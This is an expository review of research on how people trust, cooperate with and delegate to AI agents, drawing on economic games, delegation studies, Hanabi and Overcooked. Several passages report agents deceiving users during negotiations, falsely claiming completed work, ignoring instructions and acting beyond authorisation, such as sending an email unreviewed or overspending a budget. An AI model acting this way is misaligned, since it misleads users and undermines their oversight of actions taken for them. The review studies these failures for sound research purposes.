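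Participants who believed the assistant was more accurate let it answer more often. The role of self-confidence is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, confident people relied less on the assistant than others who thought it was equally accurate, but according to its introduction, confidence did not predict people's choices once the researchers controlled for beliefs.

The participants saw the correct answer after every round, an advantage that users often lack. A programmer can run an agent's code, but a traveller may never find out that there was a better hotel. Other experiments have found that a few visible mistakes can reduce trust in an algorithm by more than Bayes' rule justifies. The slow updating in this study is an average over successes and failures, so participants may still have overreacted to particular errors.

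### Plans that sound right

People might judge an agent better if they could inspect its plan and supervise its work. He and colleagues tested this with 248 people and an assistant running on GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model that was already old when the study came out. The assistant handled six everyday tasks:

- exchanging currency;
- paying off a credit card;
- booking a television repair;
- setting alarms;
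- booking flights;
- planning a trip to Japan.

The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps and then turned each step into an action, such as a payment. This took place in a simulation, so no real money was at stake.

He and colleagues compared four groups of participants. One group could edit the assistant's plan, one could approve or correct each action, one could do both, and one could do neither. The researchers expected people who took part in these ways to judge better when to trust the assistant, because editing a plan resembles looking for faults in a program.

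Taking part helped people repair imperfect plans and correct errors during execution, which improved the results of the tasks, but it did not calibrate their trust. He and colleagues suggest that some wrong plans were plausible enough to mislead people. For example, the step "check the card's debt and repay it" sounds sensible, but the assistant could carry out only one action per main step, so it might perform only one of the two.

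Taking part also demanded a lot of mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks their edits made the plan worse. Wheeler and colleagues later summarised the study as showing that plan quality and user involvement shaped trust, its calibration and team performance. Readers could take this to mean that involvement improved calibration, but He and colleagues did not find that.

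The researchers tested calibration strictly. After seeing the plan, participants said whether they trusted it to give a correct result. A "yes" counted as calibrated only if an expert had given the plan full marks, so trust in a plan with one missing detail counted as misplaced. The choice of tasks also makes it hard to tell what people were reacting to, because all three high-risk tasks came with imperfect plans and all three low-risk tasks came with correct ones. A participant who distrusted every plan that involved money or repairs would have looked well calibrated without noticing any errors.

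A well-written plan is weak evidence that an agent will do the job properly. The agent's stated confidence may be no better, since some agents overstate their confidence when they gain from being used. Checking the result is safer when the user can do it.

### Expecting cooperation and exploiting it

In a mixed-motive game, a person can trust an agent completely to cooperate and exploit it for that reason. *Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played economic games with another person or an AI agent. People didn't mistrust their AI partners, but they were less inclined to cooperate with them than with human partners.

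*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 604 people from an earlier American study with 600 in Japan. Some played the Trust game, in which the first player can stop, giving both players 30 points, or hand the decision to the second player. The second player can then give both 70, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Others played the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Participants earned real money for their points, and the AI agent cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

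| Share who cooperated | US, with a person | US, with AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

First players in both countries were at least as willing to take a risk on an AI agent as on a person. But among American second players, 75% repaid a person's cooperation and only 34% repaid an AI agent's. Mistrust can't explain this gap, because the second players already knew that the first player had cooperated. Karpus and colleagues call this greater readiness to take advantage of cooperative machines "algorithm exploitation".

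Guilt may explain part of the difference between the countries. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited an AI agent reported average guilt of 2.5, compared with 0.7 among Americans. The researchers had made no prediction about emotions, so this explanation needs a separate test.

The paper's data don't establish its claim that exploitation is "absent in Japan". Japanese second players also cooperated less with AI than with people, by 10 percentage points, although the gap could have been due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States. The difference between the countries is significant in the Trust game (p = .006) and with both games combined (p = .008), but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma alone.

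*Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in Spain in which people played the Prisoner's Dilemma either once or for a fixed number of rounds. In single games, people were as likely to cooperate with an artificial agent as with a person, unlike the Americans in Karpus and colleagues' study. In repeated games, they were less likely to cooperate with an agent than with a person. When they expected their partner to cooperate, they were also more likely to exploit an agent than a person.

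Acting on behalf of a human did not protect the Spanish agents from exploitation. A driver who cuts in front of a self-driving car because it is sure to brake also delays its passengers. An agent that always gives way may therefore represent its owner badly, however much other people trust it.

Not every experiment finds people reluctant to cooperate with machines. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) had 126 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with a chatbot running on GPT-5.2, and found a high level of cooperation. Participants could chat with the agent, either before every round or only at the start of each repeated game. The data on human pairs used for comparison came from an earlier experiment, so differences between the two groups of participants could affect the comparison.

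### What persuades people to cooperate with a machine?

People may cooperate more with a fair agent than with a generous one. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) describes an experiment with 1,152 participants and language-model agents that had a selfish, cooperative or fair persona. Only the fair agents led people to cooperate about as often as they did with other people. Like the human players, these agents sometimes broke promises to cooperate that they had made before the game, but they still established cooperation as the norm.

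According to the later journal article, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, the participants were students in three Chinese cities who played ten rounds, each with a new anonymous partner, so a player who exploited a generous agent had no reason to fear that agent's response. The result may differ when people deal with one agent for months. Users might also be less forgiving of broken promises from their own assistants.

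When people keep the same partner, a conditional strategy has more effect. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, 2,118 people played with pre-programmed partners, some presented as bots and some as humans. One type of partner played "tit for tat", repeating whatever the other player did last. Compared with a partner that chose at random, the odds that a participant would cooperate were about four times as high with the tit-for-tat partner and about 2.6 times as high with one that always cooperated. Copying also worked better than unconditional generosity in Hintze and Adami's simulation.

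## How much should people let an agent do on its own?

People can let an agent act alone when it knows what they want and they can easily undo its mistakes. Approving an action first makes more sense if the action can't be undone, if other people will see it, or if the agent has to guess what the user wants. The decision depends on more than trust, because a user may trust an agent to write a good email and still want to read it before it goes out.

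### From adviser to delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of dividing a decision between a person and an agent. They come from a scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978, which runs from full human control to full machine control. An adviser proposes an action and the person decides whether to take it. A coach comments on an action the person proposes. A delegate decides and acts while the person watches.

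Coding agents such as Claude Code offer a similar choice. The user can limit the agent to planning, have it ask before each change to the program, or let it make changes without asking. The second setting is between adviser and delegate, since the agent does the work but needs the user's approval before it takes effect.

| Arrangement | What the agent does | What the person gives up |
|---|---|---|
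| Coach | Comments on the person's own plan | Little except time |
| Adviser | Suggests an action | Control over which options to consider |
| Acting after approval | Prepares an action and carries it out once the person agrees | First-hand knowledge of how the agent got there |
| Acting alone | Decides and acts | The chance to stop an action before it takes effect |

A software agent that lists three flights for a traveller may leave out a fourth that she would have liked better. If the agent fills in the booking and waits for her approval, she sees the price and the departure time but may not notice that it turned down the checked bag. If it books without asking her, she learns these details from the receipt. The losses add up, because an agent that acts alone also chooses which flights to consider and fills in the booking.

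### Three kinds of help in a bargaining game

Zhu and colleagues had 243 people play a bargaining game in groups of three. Each player had chips of several colours and knew only what the chips were worth to them. On each turn, one player offered a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the program picked one of them at random to make the trade. The game ended after nine turns, and players earned money for the value they had gained. A swap could benefit both sides, but each side also wanted a larger share of the gain.

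Every group played one game with an adviser, one with a coach and one with a delegate, in random order. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, and players could choose on each turn whether to use the one available. Once a player called on the delegate, they couldn't change or veto its move. In simulations, groups made up only of these agents had achieved 59.5% of the largest possible gain, compared with 53.7% for groups of people in an earlier experiment. The researchers didn't tell participants about this advantage.

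| Kind of help | Players who would choose it again | Change in the group's gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 |
| None | 21% | (comparison group) |

The preference for the adviser over the delegate is well established (p < .001), but the delegate's advantage is less certain. It was statistically significant on its own (p = .033) but not after correcting for three comparisons (p = .10). The comparison group also came from the earlier experiment, so participants weren't randomly assigned to play with or without help.

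Zhu and colleagues explain the result by a "human filter". Players with an adviser used it for 55% of their offers and changed 29% of its suggestions, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. Only 31% of the coach's users changed their offer after hearing its comments. The delegate's offers reached the other players unchanged. Even with this filtering, accepted trades that began with the adviser's help produced more value for the two traders (3.20) than those that players proposed unaided (2.68).

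The filter explains only part of the difference. Accepted trades that started with AI help were almost as valuable in the adviser games as in the delegate games (3.20 and 3.29), and there were almost as many of them (158 and 160). People did better in the delegate games largely because the offers they made without help were better (3.11, compared with 2.68 in the adviser games). Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's offers improved the market for everyone, but it is unclear why the adviser's offers, which were almost as good, didn't. They acknowledge that good bargainers may have preferred to play by hand when a delegate was the only help available.

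### Did the users make a mistake?

A player who cared only about money might have done better with the delegate, but choosing the adviser cost little. An 8.4-point gain for the group is about 2.8 points per player, on top of the 17.9 points that players without help had averaged. The average bonus was $4.50, so choosing the adviser would have cost a player about 60 cents in a session that paid about $14.50.

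The adviser also lets users get the same moves the delegate would have made, by accepting every suggestion, while leaving them free to reject bad ones. Choosing the adviser is therefore a mistake only for people who will reject too many good suggestions or run out of time to consider them. Running out of time was a real risk in this game, because each turn lasted 60 seconds and the model took more than ten seconds to reply.

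Some players may have valued control for its own sake. "I also like that I still have full control," one wrote about the adviser. Zhu and colleagues favour another explanation, algorithm aversion, which is people's reluctance to rely on a program that might err, even when it outperforms them. Earlier research found that people accept such programs more readily if they can alter the results. Zhu and colleagues also point out that the small, even swaps people prefer can signal fairness, which matters more between colleagues than between strangers who trade for nine turns.

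The experiment can't separate these motives because the participants didn't know how well the agent bargained. If the researchers had told half of them, and that half had still preferred the adviser, the result would have been better evidence that people value control itself.

### What people want to keep for themselves

The survey of everyday tasks by Wheeler and colleagues gives some evidence that doubts about an agent's ability aren't the only reason people limit what it does. People who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted an agent to do less, even after the researchers accounted for trust in the agent. Concern about privacy made no clear difference after they accounted for trust and the other factors.

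On a scale from 0 (the agent does nothing) to 4 (it does everything), the average preference was 2.40 for travel and 2.37 for communication, but 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. In 32% of the answers about mental health, people wanted the agent to do none of the task, compared with 10% for travel.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted at least some automation how the agent should do the task. In about 48% of the usable answers, people wanted the agent to carry out the task itself, and in 66% they wanted help or advice. Some wanted both. The researchers conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and a person keeps control of important decisions. For example, one respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming one.

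However, people explicitly kept the right to review the work or make the final decision in only 8.8% of the answers, which is weak evidence that people generally want to approve what an agent does. The share who want this may be higher, since the question was about how the agent should work and didn't mention approval.

### A market without human approval

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 of the company's employees let agents buy and sell belongings for them. Claude, Anthropic's language model, first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. Each volunteer's agent then had $100 to spend and bargained with the others in the company's messaging system. The volunteers couldn't step in, and their agents couldn't consult them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees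 then exchanged the goods.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, but only the deals from one counted. In that version and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each volunteer's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Across all four versions, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku on average, and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences are large in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

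The volunteers didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance (p = .345).

This is weaker evidence of blindness than it looks, because 28 people are too few to reveal a moderate preference. The average can also be close to 4 even when individual deals are unfair, if some favour one side and some the other.

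Requiring owners to approve each deal would have prevented only some of the agents' mistakes. One agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had, and he would probably have rejected the purchase. But an owner asked to approve selling a broken bike for $38 doesn't know that another agent could have got $65 for it. To judge the offer, she would need something to compare it with, such as recent prices for similar bikes or a second agent's estimate.

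Anthropic, which makes the agents, ran the project as a pilot, and its volunteers were probably more comfortable with AI than most people. They traded with colleagues, using their employer's money, in a market where nobody was trying to exploit the agents. The price differences come only from completed deals, so Opus may have found better trading partners as well as bargained harder. Anthropic let the agents trade without human oversight but says it doesn't recommend using them that way in the real world.

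### Errors that approval would miss

Anthropic compares its results with those of *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which also examined how a model's size affects its bargaining. An agent that ignores a spending limit, like the one that overspent on an iPhone, can cost its user far more than a few dollars. Requiring the user to approve each purchase would catch that error, because she knows her budget.

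It would be less useful against the errors that Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, found. They built a simulated market in which agents bought from Mexican restaurants or hired contractors for invented customers. The benefit to customer $i$ from purchase $j$ was

$$U_{ij} = V_i F_{ij} - P_j$$

Here $V_i$ is what a suitable purchase is worth to the customer, $P_j$ is the price, and $F_{ij}$ is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set $V_i$ at twice the average price of the items. For example, if a meal usually costs $10, a customer who buys a suitable one for $9 gains $11. If the customer also asked for outdoor seating and the restaurant has none, the customer loses $9.

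When agents got the three best matches for each request, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. When they had to search for themselves, increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced the customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could choose from. All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, so a quick reply gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as a better offer.

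These models date from 2025 or earlier and the customers weren't real, so the figures are a poor guide to how much users would lose today. They suggest a weakness in user approval, because a user who sees one acceptable meal at a fair price has no reason to refuse it. To judge the choice, she would need the agent to show her which alternatives it rejected and how many businesses it never contacted.

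### Delegation regret

Users can be unhappy with an agent's action even when it does the job well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students five tasks to do with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

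| Task | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students named this as the riskiest part of the task. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent did more than the user would have authorised, even though it made no error. One student had told the agent to send the email but still thought a person should have reviewed it, so the instruction apparently wasn't meant to approve whatever the agent wrote.

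Pochampally and colleagues suggest that what mattered was that the email was irreversible and went to someone else, rather than how much was at stake. They had classed the assignment check as the highest-stakes task, yet the students were happy to let the agent do it on its own. But the agent only had to identify the right file, and the student still had to submit it.

The email task was the only one in which the agent did something final and the only one that involved another person, so the study can't show which of these mattered, as Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers could separate the two by testing other actions, such as deleting a private file without a backup, which is final but which nobody else sees, or posting a public comment, which others can see but the user can delete. The students also rated the email task as the least successful of the five, so some of their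 distrust may have been about the email itself.

An agent doesn't need approval for every action that might surprise people. Eight students were startled to find that an agent had saved their schedule as a file without telling them. A short notice would have been enough, because anyone who didn't want the file could delete it.

### What users complain about

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums about AI and used a language model to find those in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. They found 6,623 reports of such failures.

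| The agent... | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan | 11.5% |
| claimed to have done something it hadn't | 10.3% |
| did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| took an important step without asking | 4.2% |
| asked when it should have carried on | 1.2% |

Complaints that an agent asked too little were more than three times as common as complaints that it asked too much. One user described approving a plan and then finding that the agent had done something else without saying so, so approving a plan may not ensure that the agent follows it.

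The table shows what people write about, which isn't necessarily what happens most often. Mittal and colleagues also described the failures to 73 experienced users and asked which they had encountered. The resulting ranking was unrelated to the one from Reddit. These users also thought the most serious failures were the hardest to notice, which is a problem for any arrangement that relies on users to step in when something goes wrong.

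### Does it help if the user is present?

Involving the user can improve an agent's results, but it can also lead the agent to mislead the user. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents negotiating with and without a user, in 11,200 runs of seven games with eight language models. Agents working alone had a full written description of the user's preferences. The others had to ask the user about those preferences, could consult the user during the negotiation and needed the user's consent to the final deal. Another language model played the user.

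Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. When the user answered questions at the start and then left everything to the agent, the gain was 7.0%, about half as much. There was no gain when the user's replies were never more helpful than "I'll leave it to you".

But in 14.3% of the games with a user, the agent misled the user, usually by misreporting the negotiation. In one game, the agent urged the user to accept a deal, claiming that the seller wouldn't lower the price, although the seller had never said so. Even when the user left everything to the agent, the agent misled them in 8.6% of games. How often agents misled users varied widely by model, from 1.6% of games for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

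These figures have no counterpart in the games without a user, so the agents' treatment of the other side is a fairer comparison. False statements, invented deadlines and similar misconduct towards the other side rose from 2.6% of cases without a user to 5.5% with one. Longer conversations explained about a third of the increase. The agents didn't earn more by misleading the user or mistreating the other side. The rates depend on a language model's judgement, and real users might ask harder questions than the simulated ones.

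Users often approve an agent's description of an action without seeing the action itself. In the games, users couldn't read the messages between the two agents. If an agent reports an offer of $52 when the real offer is $48, the user's consent doesn't protect her. A safer approval screen would take the price and terms directly from the transaction, not from the agent's summary.

### The dispute over human approval

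One argument for requiring approval is that without it, agents gradually push people out of decisions. A traveller who always leaves her bookings to an agent stops learning which routes exist and what they cost, so she becomes a worse judge of its choices and has more reason to leave them to it. Responsibility can also become unclear. Zhu and colleagues point out that if an agent makes a deal that goes wrong, the blame could fall on its user, the program or its developer. If the user had to approve the deal, at least one person agreed to it beforehand.

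The opposing argument is that constantly approving an agent's actions is tiring and soon becomes automatic. A user who clicks "yes" without reading isn't really making the decision, but may still be blamed for it. One Reddit user described "babysitting" an agent for several times as long as the work itself would have taken. Participants in a study by He and colleagues also found supervising an agent tiring.

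This is better evidence that supervision takes effort than that approval becomes automatic. The students in Pochampally and colleagues' study dealt with only one email, so nobody knows whether they would still have read the hundredth preview. To test this directly, researchers could hide a few wrong actions among many right ones and measure how often users caught them as the number of requests grew.

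If people do start approving requests automatically, it makes sense for an agent to ask about only a few important actions rather than all of them. People who worry about being pushed out of decisions also have reason to want fewer requests, since they stay involved only if they consider the options, and they won't do that fifty times a day.

### Which actions need approval first?

Let $w$ be the chance that the user would reject an action if she looked at it properly, $L$ the loss if it goes ahead anyway, $d$ the chance that she spots the problem when asked, and $c$ the cost of her attention. If she never rejects a good action, approval is worth having when

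$$w \, d \, L > c$$

If the user can reverse an action and notices in time, $L$ is small, because she loses only the effort of undoing it. $L$ is larger if other people see the action, since she can't make a professor forget a clumsy email. Unclear preferences raise $w$, because the agent has to guess.

The figures below are invented, with $d = 0.9$ and $c = 1$.

| Action | $w$ | $L$ | Average loss prevented | Ask first? |
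|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the user's files | 1% | 1 | 0.01 | No |
| Book a refundable ticket, preferences unclear | 30% | 3 | 0.8 | No |
| Book a non-refundable ticket, preferences clear | 1% | 100 | 0.9 | No |
| Book a non-refundable ticket, preferences unclear | 30% | 100 | 27 | Yes |
| Email a professor | 10% | 50 | 4.5 | Yes |

Because $w$ and $L$ are multiplied, an irreversible action matters most when the agent is also unsure what the user wants. The third action's irreversibility doesn't justify asking about it on its own, but it would if the ticket cost a little more.

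The example also shows that unnecessary requests can do harm. Suppose the user has to approve all five kinds of action and gets so used to it that $d$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Approving the email now prevents an average loss of only 0.5, which is less than the burden of approving it. Because of the requests about files and refundable tickets, the important request about the email is no longer worth making. Another drawback of asking is that people may reject good suggestions, as they did in the bargaining game.

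Pochampally and colleagues propose letting users set permissions by type of action, so that an agent can search files freely but must ask before it sends an email. They warn that with too many settings, people may allow everything or forbid everything.

Zhu and colleagues suggest a veto window, in which the agent announces an action, waits a few minutes and goes ahead unless the user objects. This lets the user stop an irreversible action before it happens, and she doesn't have to do anything if she is satisfied. It is a poor safeguard when the agent is buying an expensive ticket, because her silence may only mean that she hasn't looked at her phone. When her preferences are unclear, the agent should ask about them before it starts, because by the time it requests approval it has already guessed.

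A good record can justify dropping some approvals. If a user has sent fifty of the agent's emails to colleagues without changing a word, $w$ is probably low for the next one. That record is much weaker evidence about the agent's first email to her new landlord, where a mistake might also do her more harm.

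## How can one tell whether cooperation has succeeded?

A high team score isn't enough to show that a person and an agent have cooperated. One also needs separate comparisons to find out what each would have achieved alone, whether the agent can do as well with other people, and whether the result left anyone else worse off.

### Why a partnership has no obvious measure

In a contest, the opponent provides the standard. Beating a champion is informative because the champion was trying to prevent it.

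A team's score doesn't show how much each partner contributed, so whether cooperation looks successful depends on what the score is compared with. Suppose an agent and a person serve six soups together in Overcooked. If the person would have served three alone, the agent doubled the score. If the agent would have served five beside someone who stood still, the person added only one. If two people would have served seven, the person would have done better with a human partner.

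The score may also leave out something the person wanted, such as learning the recipe. Chess players agree that the aim is to win, but partners often haven't said everything they want from working together.

### From copies to regular users

Researchers have five main ways to test a partner, listed here from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Measure | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
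| Score with a copy | Whether the agent can do the task at all | Private conventions that no other partner knows |
| Cross-play score | Whether it can work with other agents | Habits that agents share and people don't |
| Score with a human proxy | Whether it fits recorded human play | How people learn, tire or change their minds |
| Score with real people | Whether it can work with people at first | What happens once they know each other |
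| Results over long use | Whether the partnership keeps working | People who gave up, and other causes of the results |

A cross-play score depends heavily on who the other agents are. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* includes agents trained by off-belief learning. In this method, the first agent relies only on what the game reveals, without guessing at a partner's conventions, and each later agent learns to play with the one before it. In Hanabi, the fourth such agent averaged 24.2 points with a copy of itself and 23.9 with agents from other runs of the same method, both higher than an Other-Play agent's averages. But in a mixed pool of unrelated agents, including one that moved at random, it averaged 13.5 points, while the Other-Play agent averaged 16.4.

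When people rated these partners, they gave the off-belief agents some of the highest ratings and the Other-Play agent a low one. A developer who relied on the mixed pool would have chosen the partner that people liked less.

Long-term use is the most realistic test but the hardest to interpret. People who dislike an agent stop using it, so those who remain may give too favourable a picture. A programmer who works faster after a year with an agent may be faster because of the extra year's experience, so researchers need a comparison group.

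*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* distinguishes how closely partners work within one task from how far they develop shared routines across many tasks. For example, someone can work intensively with a chatbot once, or use it lightly every day for a year. The paper's experiments mostly concern cooperation within a task, since people played only two Hanabi games with each partner. It calls for longer studies.

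### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat exactly, so researchers often use human proxies. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built four proxies for Hanabi, two for teams of two and two for teams of three, so that every developer could test with the same partners.

A neural network learned to imitate players using 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from an online Hanabi community. It played badly in situations that were rare in the recordings. In three-player games with copies of itself, this kind of imitator lost all its lives about 71% of the time.

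The researchers then trained the imitators further by having them play with copies of themselves, with a penalty for departing from human play like the one earlier researchers had used in Diplomacy. The finished three-player proxies scored zero in only about 0.3% of games with copies of themselves.

Dizdarević and colleagues checked in three ways whether the proxies still played like people. First, they paired the proxies with the original imitators, and the pairs mostly either played very well together or failed completely. The high scores suggest that the proxies and imitators still shared conventions, and the researchers attribute the failures to the imitators' brittleness.

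Second, they tested the proxies on human games kept out of the training data. The two-player proxies' top prediction matched the human's next move 63% of the time, and the human's move was among their four most likely predictions 95% of the time. The imitators had been slightly more accurate, by 3 and 8 percentage points. Finally, the proxies gave hints about as often as people did and had about as much information as people about the cards they played. This last check is the weakest, because two players can hint equally often but mean different things by their hints.

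All three checks compare the proxies with one community, whose members follow a published set of conventions and usually score above 23. The proxies may therefore be poor stand-ins for a family playing Hanabi for the first time. The proxies respond to what a partner does during a game but don't learn from one game to the next. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the ultimate check is to have people play with the proxies, but they hadn't yet done this.

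The researchers keep the proxies on their own server so that developers can't train an agent specifically to play well with them. A developer registers in advance and gets one run of 1,000 games. The researchers released only 3,079 of the human games for training. The first results are below. A team that lost all its lives scored zero.

| Agent | Two players: mean (median) | Three players: mean (median) |
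|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 (22) | Not tested |
| Best response to an imitator | 19.41 (20) | 11.89 (12) |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 (16) | 11.55 (6) |
| Other-Play | 13.91 (19) | 12.87 (18) |
| Imitator with further practice | 12.76 (15) | 14.03 (16) |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 (14) | 6.34 (0) |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 (0) | 14.62 (18) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 (0) | 14.38 (18) |
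| Plain imitator | 2.12 (0) | 3.31 (0) |
| Proxies with one another | 22.76 (23) | 20.86 (21) |

Other-Play's median score in two-player games was a good 19 points, but complete failures pulled its mean down to 13.91. Whether that makes it a good partner depends on how much harm a failure does. An agent that usually performs very well but sometimes fails completely might be acceptable in a card game but not in an operating theatre.

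Off-belief learning won the two-player contest without any human data, but the rules gave the other methods little data to learn from. When the researchers trained a best response to an imitator of the whole dataset, it averaged 22.59, almost as much as the proxies did with one another. That score may be high partly because the proxies learned from the same games.

The challenge also tested how well each agent could predict human moves in two-player games. Of all the entrants, the plain imitator was the best predictor but the worst partner. The agent that played the best response to an imitator made some of the worst predictions but ranked second as a partner. Predicting what people will do and knowing how to respond are therefore separate skills, so a test of one can't replace a test of the other.

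### How well do language models play Hanabi?

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models in teams of two to five, with 40 games per model. Each team consisted of copies of one model, and play between copies is the weakest measure in the list. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. Models trained to reason at length generally scored above 13, and the others below 10. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

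These scores aren't comparable with those in the challenge, because teams kept their points after losing all their lives. Under this rule, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 in two-player games with a copy of itself. It averaged 5.43 with the proxies, but both the scoring rule and the partner were different, so we can't tell from these averages how much worse it does with human-like players.

A Hanabi score also depends on skills other than cooperation, such as keeping track of the cards. In one version of the test, the game program gave each model the information it could deduce about the cards from earlier hints. In another, the models had to keep track of this themselves, as people do. Average scores were lower in the second version, by about 1.2 points for OpenAI's o3 and about 3.7 points for both o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model with a low score may therefore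 have understood its partner's intentions but lost track of the cards.

Ramesh and colleagues ran one small cross-play test, in which a single copy of Grok 3 Mini joined a team of o4-minis. The mixed teams scored between the averages for teams of only o4-minis (11.3) and only Grok 3 Minis (14.9). Bard and colleagues, by contrast, saw scores collapse in cross-play between self-play agents. Language models perhaps avoid this because they have learned many of the same human conventions. However, the test covered only one pair of models and included no people.

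The researchers also trained a small model on ratings of Hanabi moves and then gave it a different cooperative task. Ten copies each proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The copies couldn't see one another's proposals and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They won about 61% of these games before the Hanabi training and about 72% after it. This suggests the skill carries over to other tasks. But the model also got better at following instructions and at answering questions about long texts, so a general improvement could explain part of the gain.

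### When one partner does most of the work

*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) presents software for running experiments with people and agents. McDonald and Gonzalez demonstrated it in Cramped Room, Overcooked's smallest kitchen. After excluding inactive players, they had data from 23 people who each played 20 games with a self-play agent, and from 18 pairs of people who played 20 games together.

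The pairs of people improved steadily, while the scores of people playing with the agent stayed about the same. The agent did much better with a copy of itself, serving about 7.5 dishes a game. McDonald and Gonzalez explain that the agent could do most of the cooking alone, which made it hard to see whatever the person was learning. A good score in such a game may therefore show only that the person kept out of the agent's way.

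Over time, the people who played with the agent delivered a larger share of the dishes, though the total didn't rise. They may simply have taken over the last step while the agent filled the pots, so their larger share of deliveries doesn't necessarily mean that they were contributing more.

Two changes would make the score easier to interpret. Researchers could pair the agent with a partner who stands still, as in the example with six soups, to measure how much a real person adds. They could also use a kitchen such as Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve a soup alone, so both must have contributed to every soup served.

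The masking also occurs in competitive games. McDonald and Gonzalez had people play a simple volleyball game against an agent or another person. One side's point is the other's loss, so they used rally length as a sign of skill. Rallies were longer against the agent than against a person, which they attribute to the agent reliably returning the ball.

They describe all of this as a proof of concept. The samples are small, and they recruited the two Overcooked groups separately instead of assigning people at random. The experiment is still a useful warning about short tests, because the human pairs improved and the others didn't, so a comparison in the first game would have given a different result from one in the twentieth.

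### Is the team better than either partner alone?

Let $H$ be the person's score alone, $A$ the agent's and $T$ the team's. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others, separates two standards:

$$\text{augmentation} = T - H, \qquad \text{synergy} = T - \max(H, A)$$

If the person scores 70 alone, the agent 77 and the team 74, augmentation is 4 and synergy is −3. The agent helped the person, but the team would have scored more if the person had left everything to the agent.

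In the earlier insurance claims example, which had the same individual scores, relying on the agent only for routine claims gave a score of 85, a synergy of 8.

Positive synergy is also called complementarity. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats it as a yes-or-no property of a team on a particular task and set of cases, so teams that score 78 and 85 both pass. Passing on last year's claims doesn't guarantee passing on next year's. The paper also points out that partners working together can reach an answer neither proposed at first, which they can't do by choosing between their two initial answers.

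The 2024 meta-analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed differences in standard deviations so that results from tasks with different scoring systems could be combined. On average, teams of people and AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two partners alone.

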